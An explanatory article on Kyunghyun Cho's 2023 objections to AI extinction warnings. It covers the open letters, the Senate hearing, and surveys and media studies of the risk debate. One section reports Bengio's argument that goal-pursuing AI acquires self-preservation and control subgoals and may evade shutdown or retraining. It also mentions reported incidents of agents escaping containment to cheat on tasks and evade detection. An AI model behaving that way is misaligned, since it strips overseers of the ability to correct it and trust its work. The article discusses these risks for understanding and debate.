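# Kyunghyun Cho's criticism of AI extinction warnings

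## Who Cho is and which warnings he was answering

Kyunghyun Cho is a machine-learning researcher and professor at New York University (NYU). In mid-2023, several of the best-known scientists in his field were warning that artificial intelligence might one day kill everyone. Cho objected in an interview with the technology news site VentureBeat, *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges ‘hero scientist’ narrative*. He said talk of existential risk was "sucking the air out of the room", drawing attention away from the harms AI was already doing and the benefits it could bring soon. He also disliked how the press and the petitions gave prominence to a few celebrated researchers, which he called the hero scientist narrative.

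Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk is broader and includes outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its future, for example because people never again decide anything important. Most of the warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, rather than the chatbots of 2023. Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend and value, and Cho was co-writing papers on it at the time. Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, and it funds much of the work on AI risk. Cho told VentureBeat that he was not a fan of the movement and that it was driving the talk about AGI.

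Cho did not say that extinction is impossible, though some readers thought he had. Anwar (2023) summarised the interview under the headline *There's No Chance Of Human Extinction Due To AI Advancements*, which was in quotation marks although Cho never said those words. In the interview he listed a rogue AI with nuclear weapons and climate change as things that "can be dangerous". He said it was incorrect that AI is going to kill us all, and equally incorrect that it is going to cure everything. He said a letter declaring that there is absolutely no way a rogue AI could appear would be "ridiculous", which could mean either that nobody can know such a thing or that the scenario does not deserve a letter. He gave no probability of his own, saying he was one individual whose authority on such forecasts was "not well-calibrated". His disagreement with the warnings was therefore mostly about emphasis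 and authority, so evidence that extinction is more likely than he supposed would weaken his position but would not settle the disagreement.

### Cho's work

Cho's opinion counted because he had helped build the technology the warnings were about, and had worked on it with Yoshua Bengio, one of the people he was now contradicting. According to the biography on his website, Cho received his doctorate from Aalto University in Finland in April 2014, then worked under Bengio as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Montreal until the summer of 2015. In 2014 he, Bengio and Dzmitry Bahdanau wrote the first paper on attention for machine translation. Attention lets a network weigh how much each word of a sentence matters to the word it is about to produce, and the transformer, the design ChatGPT is built on, uses it throughout. The host of the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Attention,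 World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* said that Cho's papers had been cited 200,000 times.

At the time of the interview, Cho was an associate professor at NYU and spent half his working time at Genentech, a biotechnology company. There he used computational methods to design antibodies and drugs with Prescient Design, which he had co-founded in early 2021 and Genentech had bought late that year. He had also been a research scientist at Facebook AI Research from 2017 to 2020. He knew Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and said he had "immense respect" for them.

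Cho left Genentech in January 2026. He now holds NYU's Glen de Vries chair in health statistics, is also a professor in computer science and data science there, and directs the university's Global Frontier AI Lab with LeCun. On 29 September 2026, Ortet (2026) announced its launch as an AI laboratory for health, with Cho as co-founder and chief executive and a $500 million commitment from Thoreau, a health-technology company. This role is consistent with his 2023 comment to VentureBeat that he tried to show younger researchers work with "small but tangible benefits". It also gives him a commercial interest in AI's reputation, though several people who signed the extinction warning had larger ones.

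### The warnings of spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, early in 2023. The first of the public warnings was the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which the institute dates 22 March. Yoshua Bengio co-signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. The signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The letter also called for governments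 to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm caused by AI, and fund safety research, among other measures.

The signatories of that letter raised present and extreme worries in the same paragraph. They asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and take over all the jobs, and whether people should build nonhuman minds that might replace them and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter does not use the word "extinction". More than 1,000 people signed it in March, and the institute's count has since reached 31,810.

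On Monday 1 May, Hinton announced that he had left Google. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He advised scientists not to scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. Brown adds in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

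Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May and called for regulation. Cho read the whole transcript and was disappointed. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk.

VentureBeat's page carries no date, but Cho gave the interview within four days of the Statement's release. The interviewer asked him about the Statement, which came out on 30 May, and Anwar's summary was online by Saturday 3 June. Cho complained, "Now they even call it literal 'extinction'", and the wording of the warnings had indeed become stronger between March and the end of May.

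### The case the signatories made

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it initially, with Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list. Altman signed, as did the heads of two other leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

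Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was kept short to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about which dangers mattered or what to do about them (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). A menu of 30 possible interventions, he said, "dilutes the message". The Center wrote in a preamble that it also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A view is common knowledge when the people who hold it also know that the others hold it. Hendrycks believed that many in the field had voiced their worries only in private, each supposing that there were only a handful of "doomers".

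The Statement was a single sentence, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it left open what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought they were, how to reduce them and who should do so. Some signatories had their own proposals. A week earlier, Altman and two colleagues had called for an international safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Altman also favoured government licences for the makers of the largest models. But the Statement did not include these measures, and we can't assume that the other signatories supported them.

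The Statement did not explain how an AI could escape human control, but individual signatories had written about this elsewhere. Bengio had given an account that spring, which the Center discussed shortly before releasing the Statement. He expected that AI systems, which had so far pursued goals mainly in games such as chess and Go, would soon pursue them by acting in the world. He saw several ways for this to go wrong. A malicious person could tell a system to do harm. People could specify a goal badly, so that the system misunderstood what they wanted. A system could adopt subgoals that served its assigned goal but caused too much harm. In the longer term, something like natural selection could favour systems that behaved selfishly to secure their own survival.

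The fear of losing control rests mainly on the subgoals. In his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains the reasoning more fully than the 2023 reports did. Developers train a system by trial and error, making behaviour they judge good more likely. The resulting system behaves as if it were choosing actions for their effect on some goal. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it are useful subgoals for almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding effective actions will tend to pursue them even though nobody asked it to. Larger systems trained for longer are better at finding such actions. This requires neither malice nor consciousness. If the system can also out-plan the people in charge of it, it may be able to get around their attempts to switch it off or retrain it, since these would be obstacles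 to its goal. People would then have no dependable way to correct whatever was wrong with the goal. The worst case is extinction, in which what the system does to reach its goal is incompatible with human survival.

The argument's main strength is that it explains how AI could become dangerous without anyone building a hostile machine. However, it holds only for systems that pursue goals, and only if their abilities advance faster than the methods of controlling them. Bengio calls his account of the behaviour a set of hypotheses and says the outcome is not inevitable. In 2023 both conditions were largely forecasts, and the sceptics whom Roose reported thought the technology too immature to threaten anyone's existence. Three years later, Bengio described actual incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to evade detection. Those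 incidents support the early steps of the argument but are still far from establishing its last one.

The case for acting early does not depend on extinction being likely. People usually compare risks by multiplying the chance of a loss by its size. A 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting future generations. Cutting the chance to 0.9 per cent would save an expected 8 million lives, and few public programmes can be expected to save that many. These figures are illustrative, as the Statement contains no estimate. Extinction is also permanent. Societies usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so the precautions have to come first.

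Hendrycks argued from precedent. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he recalled that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted AI researchers to have the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed. In Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023), the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who also signed the statement, said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years before and hoped that it might for once deal with a danger in time.

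A well-known weakness of this multiplication is that, if the loss is large enough, even a fanciful probability can justify precautions against almost anything. The signatories therefore need some evidence that the chance is more than negligible, and a measure that would lower it. Cho's remark that such forecasts always contain a subjective element bears on the evidence. A measure is easier to find in the pause letter than in the Statement.

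The signatories did not ask anyone to neglect AI's present harms. In its press release, the Center called it crucial to address the harms people were already feeling, and Hendrycks, quoted by CNN (2023), wrote that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why the company heads on the list kept releasing and improving a technology that frightened them so much. The pause letter suggests an answer, which may be true but is also convenient for those who give it. Its signatories described the laboratories as locked in a race, in which a company that stops alone falls behind. That would explain why they demanded a pause that covered all key actors and had government backing.

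Bengio has since become more hopeful, but he still has doubts. In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his work at LawZero, a nonprofit he started in 2025, had persuaded him that it is possible to build AI without hidden goals. Yet when Transformer asked him in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) whether researchers would solve alignment in time, he answered "I really don't know". In September he warned that the misbehaviour of AI agents could grow more severe unless developers change how they train them. Hinton is still listed first among the Statement's signatories, and Goldman names both him and Bengio among those whose concern grew after the launch of ChatGPT.

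## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms and benefits

Cho thought extinction talk crowded out other subjects partly because the story is appealing. People have always been fascinated, he told VentureBeat, by the idea of making something as clever as themselves, or cleverer. He didn't mind the public enjoying it, but it bothered him that scientists and policymakers, whose job is to be critical of apparent advances, were merely excited too, some hopefully and some fearfully. He said AGI had become "a magic wand" that they waved to mesmerise people out of thinking critically. Meanwhile, he said, nobody was working out what to do about the harms AI was already causing, such as those from military AI, or the good it could already do, such as making the healthcare system better and fairer.

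Cho's claim that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms and benefits conflates two complaints, one about the amount of attention and one about its quality. Hearings, newspapers and research budgets have limited room, so time spent on extinction may leave less for other topics. People dazzled by AGI may also stop asking hard questions about AI of any kind, even if present harms get plenty of coverage. A company's promise that AGI will cure every disease may dazzle people in the same way. Most of the evidence gathered since 2023 concerns the amount of attention.

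### What the senators discussed

Cho's evidence was the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, which he said had produced "not a single potential proposal or discussion" on the immediate benefits and harms of AI. VentureBeat edited the interview for length and clarity, so it would be unwise to rely too much on one phrase. Still, the claim is specific enough to check against the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

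Cho was mostly right about the military. Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, raised the subject at the end of his questions and gave Altman one minute to say how AI could change warfare. Altman said this was far outside his expertise. Graham then asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target. "I think we shouldn't allow that," Altman answered, and when Graham asked whether it could be done, he said "Sure." The exchange ended without Altman saying who would forbid it or how anyone would check. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said later that national security raised urgent questions which the senators would not deal with that day.

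Cho was nearly right about benefits as well. Dick Durbin mentioned drug discovery, Marsha Blackburn mentioned predicting disease, and Altman mentioned an app that helps visually impaired people find their way around. Alex Padilla came closest to Cho's interest in fairness when he asked whether the companies' models served people who do not speak English. But nobody proposed a policy for making healthcare better or more equal.

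The record contradicts him on present harms, however. Altman called manipulation of voters one of his greatest concerns and wanted people to know when they were talking to an AI or seeing AI-generated content. Amy Klobuchar and two colleagues had just introduced a bill on political advertisements. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted companies to test high-risk systems for bias and show the results. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at NYU, proposed a safety review before a product reaches 100 million people, an agency with the power to recall products, and tight rules on medical and psychiatric advice from chatbots. Josh Hawley wanted to let people harmed by AI sue its makers in federal court. On jobs, Blumenthal called mass unemployment his biggest nightmare, and Altman said government would have to do most of the work of limiting the harm. But the closest thing to a policy was IBM's pledge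 to train 30 million people by 2030.

Extinction hardly came up at the hearing. Blumenthal quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. Towards the end, Marcus remarked that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks, which he thought appropriate.

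Cho's disappointment is easier to understand if he was focusing mainly on what Altman said. Altman's chief proposal was a licensing agency, and when Mazie Hirono asked what it would do, he replied that it was meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do today. One of the tests he suggested to Kennedy was whether a model can copy itself and escape. In comments published the next day by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), the defence analyst Josh Wallin found Altman's support for licensing, audits and clearer liability consistent with other expert views, but asked which measurements would be used to decide who needs a licence.

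The hearing took place two weeks before the Statement on AI Risk, so it can't show how the Statement affected lawmakers' attention. But the pause letter had been public for almost two months, and Hawley asked every witness about it. The senators had heard the warnings and still spent most of the morning on elections, privacy, copyright and jobs.

### Others who made the argument, and Bengio's reply

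Sara Hooker, then head of the nonprofit research lab Cohere for AI, made a more concrete version of Cho's complaint in a VentureBeat article of 31 May 2023, the day after the Statement came out. She thought it good that some people worked on long-term risks, but said the emphasis on them "displaces visibility and resources" for researchers trying to make today's models safer. The problems she had in mind included models that make things up, models that serve much of the world poorly, and researchers who lack the computing power to study either. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said in the same article that research funding, unlike worry, is limited. Hooker had declined to sign the Statement, and according to The Logic's *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk*, one reason was that it was short enough to recite in full during a panel.

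Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, was blunter. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use of our time…’*, reported that Gomez wanted people to worry about bot farms that flood social media with accounts indistinguishable from real ones, and about chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight. He proposed verifying that account holders are human to address the bots. Part of Gomez's case depends on his view that a takeover by AGI is exceptionally improbable. Cho's argument doesn't depend on that view, because a real danger can still receive too much attention.

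In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio wrote that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room", an objection worded much like Cho's. He replied that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of the campaign against child labour, or to stop discussing the long-term effects of warming because societies also need to adapt now. He said he would accept that he was adding noise to the debate if his critics could show that an AI catastrophe was impossible, but they had not done so, and waiting for certainty might mean acting too late because laws and treaties take years. He added that threats to democracy and human rights also deserved much more attention than they were getting.

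The climate comparison shows that a democracy can discuss two problems at once, but it does not answer Riedl's objection, because money spent on sea walls can't also be spent on cutting emissions. Bengio argues more convincingly that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction both want governments to oversee AI companies, and that their quarrel helps those who want no oversight. Kennedy's question at the hearing is a small example of how the two concerns can reinforce each other. He started from the possibility that AI could kill everyone, and Montgomery and Marcus responded with disclosure of training data, impact assessments and safety reviews before release, all of which would apply to the chatbots of 2023.

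### Public concern

The most direct test of the distraction claim involved ordinary people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants, with hypotheses registered in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how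 likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller amount in the third, where the rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If concern about existential harm displaced concern about present harms, ratings of present harms should have fallen.

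One result weakly supports Cho's criticism. In the second study, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce this result, and its estimate was 0.11 points in the opposite direction. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

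This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence against Cho's complaint, because the participants read a handful of headlines once and he was objecting to months of publicity. They could also rate every danger highly, while a senator with seven minutes of questions has to choose which ones to raise. Hoes summarized the result carefully in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

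Extinction may also be a less gripping story than Cho supposed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They write that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations and wanted messages that would mobilise people, so the finding is partly advice to fellow campaigners.

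### News coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted how often the press wrote about different dangers of AI. They analysed 16,312 English-language articles that described some negative effect of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the effects into categories, and one article could fall into several.

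| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as job losses, deception, election interference) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance, effects on mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as abuse material, toxic speech) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About one article in fourteen mentioned an existential risk, and societal risks appeared seven times as often. This suggests that existential risk did not crowd out all other concerns in the press. However, one present harm, AI's consumption of energy, water and minerals, received about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk.

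The count has weaknesses. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of the effects in a plainly wrong category. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links. Extinction could also have dominated the news for a few weeks in May and June 2023 without much changing an average over 34 months, and the count gives a front-page story and a passing mention equal weight. Nor can it show how much the press would have written about discrimination or job losses if nobody had warned of extinction.

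*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, found that when right-leaning American outlets covered the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that were unreliable or had flimsy safeguards. Someone who read only the right-leaning outlets might well have agreed with Cho that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms and benefits.

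His complaint about quality has better support. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* brings together research that describes AI coverage as led by industry and generally positive. In a 2018 study of the British press, nearly 60 per cent of the articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements, and industry supplied a third of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did. So journalists were already too easily impressed five years before the Statement, and product launches contributed more to this than predictions of doom did.

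### Lawmaking and research money

The warnings' effect on lawmaking is harder to test, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, splits the distraction claim into two steps: talk of existential risk causes politicians to focus on the future, and that focus reduces what they do about present harms. It finds these claims largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and in some cases had grown alongside the talk of extinction. This rebuts the claim that present harms were being ignored, but it doesn't fully answer Cho, because attention to those harms might have grown faster without the extinction warnings.

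The warnings reached governments. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", notes that existential risk came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit that November. But this attention does not necessarily lead to laws that address only extinction. Bengio wrote in 2024 that recent bills tended to cover both short-term and long-term risks, and that technology lobbyists had blocked or weakened many of them. If he is right, the lobbyists were a greater obstacle to rules on present harms than his warnings were.

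Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat in May 2023 that extinction warnings help large companies argue that they should write the rules. If so, the warnings would change the kind of regulation people get rather than the amount, an effect that neither the surveys nor the article counts measure. Marcus had raised a similar danger at the Senate hearing, where he warned of burdens so heavy that only the biggest companies could bear them. Altman said there that he wanted to spare small companies and open-source projects, but his licensing proposal was still open to the objection.

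Hooker's and Riedl's point about research money remains largely untested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in September, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It leaves open how the warnings affect institutions, including their funding, their expertise and the attention of regulators. The distraction claim is most plausible for institutions, since grant money spent on one project is unavailable for another.

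### Where Cho wanted the attention to go

Cho wanted the public to see the "little wins", the steady, modest successes that lose attention to sensational stories. His own attempt at such wins was his drug design work at Genentech. He also thought schools should teach the basic concepts of AI, which he said were not complicated. He did not want to publish a rival letter. Publicising small successes and teaching the basics address his complaint about neglected benefits better than his complaint about neglected harms. He had criticised Altman for having no proposal on military AI, but he offered none himself in the published interview.

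He has kept the same priorities in his later work. He and LeCun direct a laboratory at NYU whose themes include responsible AI and healthcare, and in 2026 he taught a course with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on instruction.

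## Whether famous scientists should be treated as authorities on AI risk

Cho also objected to how the warnings used famous names. He told VentureBeat that the people behind the letters "always put Geoff and Yoshua at the top" and that there was a reason for it, which he didn't state. Presumably, readers can mistake an opinion for a scientific finding when it comes from two celebrated scientists. Cho called this "a kind of heroism in science" and said machine learning had never worked that way. He said nobody had stayed in a laboratory for 20 years and come out with AGI, and that thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, had built the field over decades. He used to think hero stories were harmless fun, but the publicity of 2023 changed his mind.

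Cho's view of history may be right, but it doesn't settle whether famous scientists should be treated as authorities on AI risk. A scientist who was one of many contributors to AI may still judge its risks better than a layperson, just as an engineer who was one of thousands of people who built a bridge may know better than a passer-by whether it will stand.

### The invention of attention

Cho's best-known work is a good test of his view of history. He told its story in the Super Data Science Podcast's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI* (2026). When he joined Bengio's laboratory in August 2013, it had about 35 to 40 members. Bengio offered him four projects, two of them close to his earlier work. Cho chose the third, machine translation, although he had no training in it and thought nobody else in the laboratory had any.

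Cho's group built a neural network that read a sentence one word at a time and then wrote the translation one word at a time. A Google team led by Ilya Sutskever had a very similar idea at the same time and ran it on eight graphics processors, while Cho was using one. Google's version worked much better. Cho's group could not compete on computing power, so it needed a better algorithm. Bengio kept sending visiting students to Cho to work on translation, including an intern, Dzmitry Bahdanau. One morning Bahdanau sketched attention on paper, step by step. Cho had come in with his own idea, but about halfway through the explanation he could tell that Bahdanau's would work, and he never mentioned his. They had it working within three or four days.

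The decisive idea came from an intern when the group was looking for one because it faced a better-equipped rival, which fits Cho's view of science. But Bengio played a larger part than one would expect from the 2023 interview. He picked the problem, and Cho said that Bengio "was so right" and that he still didn't know how Bengio had foreseen it. Cho also named Bengio, LeCun and Hinton among "the visionaries" who saw today's AI coming 30 or 40 years ago, though he had objected to something very similar in the press.

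People who backed neural networks when few others did deserve to be heard on how capable the networks may become. But they have no comparable record on whether companies and governments will keep such systems under control, and they disagree with one another on that question. They can also misjudge the pace of their own field. Bengio admits in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that, until ChatGPT came out, he had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He then revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

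### Probabilities and values

Cho argued that to compare dangers, a person has to choose a probability for each possible future and a number for how good or bad it would be (a utility function). He said that both choices always involve some subjectivity, unlike the hard sciences. He thought this was "perfectly fine" and objected only to giving a few individuals' choices special weight.

A hypothetical example shows how these choices can change whether slowing AI down is justified. With about 8 billion people alive, a scientist who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent expects a loss of 800 million lives, and one who puts it at 0.01 per cent expects a loss of 800,000. In this example, slowing AI down would delay new medicines and so cause a million deaths. The first scientist should support the slowdown even if it removed only a hundredth of the risk, because that would save an expected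 8 million lives. The second should oppose it even if it removed the risk altogether, but counting generations not yet born could reverse that conclusion.

Real estimates differ even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes individual estimates from effectively zero to near certainty, including 99.9 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. No experiment can show in advance who is right, so Cho is correct that no one person's figure is authoritative, but that doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Even the lower figure in the example means 800,000 expected deaths, and someone who can't tell which scientist to believe has to take both estimates into account. If the first scientist has just a one in ten chance of being right, the combined probability is about 1 per cent, or roughly 80 million expected deaths.

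Bengio recommends something close to this in his essay. In what he calls the Bayesian approach, researchers combine all the views consistent with facts and logic, including those they disagree with. He thinks people on both sides, himself included, are prone to confirmation bias and self-serving beliefs. He found it painful to consider that his life's work might be dangerous, and he suspects that such pain leads researchers to dismiss the thought. He objects equally to certainty of doom and to ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction. He therefore claims no special authority, which is much of what Cho was asking for.

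Bengio puts more weight on acting before the evidence is in. He recalls that in 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi both wanted to be conservative about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi put at 10 per cent. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking every precaution. Bengio thinks scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but decision-makers should take precautions under uncertainty.

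Combining views has a weakness that supports Cho's criticism. High estimates dominate the average, so whoever chooses the forecasters largely decides the result, and journalists tend to choose famous and alarming ones. In September 2026, McGreevy (2026) put one employee's personal estimate in the headline *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. A day later, Chivers (2026) published *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Journalists can also misreport the scientists they admire. VentureBeat's interviewer told Cho that Bengio felt "lost", as a BBC headline had said, but Bengio writes that he never said so to anyone in the media.

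As a rule, Cho kept his estimate to himself. Katja Grace, who leads the best-known survey of AI researchers, argues against this kind of reticence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide. Her point applies to Cho too, because he was relying on some view of how urgent the larger dangers were when he encouraged students to work on small but tangible benefits.

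### Whether the worried are a fringe group

He was answering a question about effective altruism, so he may have meant only the movement's activists. But if he meant everyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, surveys of researchers can test the claim.

The best-known survey took place in October 2023, four months after Cho's interview. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The results came out in early 2024, and a journal published them in October 2025. A larger survey followed in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked about worries instead of predictions because they think predictions mask researchers' uncertainty and diversity.

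| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| Sample | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Sample as a share of people invited | 15% | 4.3% |
| Question | How likely is it that advances in AI will wipe out humanity, or leave it disempowered to a similarly lasting and serious degree? (paraphrased) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median 5% | 3.4% named existential risk |

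The question in the first column is one of several versions that Grace and colleagues gave to random groups. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, and their mean answer was 16.2 per cent, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. On these numbers, serious concern about extinction was not a fringe view in machine learning even in 2023.

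The numbers are much less reliable as forecasts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that the headlines all reported a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the question also covered outcomes that people would survive. The respondents' predictions about timing also depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, but when they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. This is good evidence for Cho's view that predictions about AI are badly calibrated, and the researchers warn that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting.

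Worried people could have been more willing to take part, which would have raised the median. AI Impacts, the Berkeley organisation that ran the survey, tried to prevent this by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in the invitation. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. Only 10.3 per cent said the subject particularly interested them. If Cho meant committed activists, he was right that they were a small minority.

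The second survey appears to support Cho much more, but it measures what researchers worry about most, not how likely they think extinction is. A researcher can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation. No single worry was common, and the largest category, malicious use, came to 10.6 per cent. Bias came to 4.5 per cent and privacy to 4.0 per cent, though neither is a fringe concern. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 per cent) and about human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk. Together the three categories make up at most 8.4 per cent of answers, since one answer could fall into several.

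The survey's low response rate is a further problem. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 of the 99,516 people they invited, or about 4.3 per cent. Still, their result supports Cho's priorities. Most respondents named something other than extinction when they were free to name any worry, and 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

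Cho might reply that many researchers have never studied the danger properly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with ideas about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people more concerned, but it is equally possible that people who are already concerned are more likely to learn about it.

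Since then, concern has become harder to call fringe. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement isn't specifically about extinction, and company employees are not a random sample of the field. But its authority comes partly from the number of signatories rather than from two famous names. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

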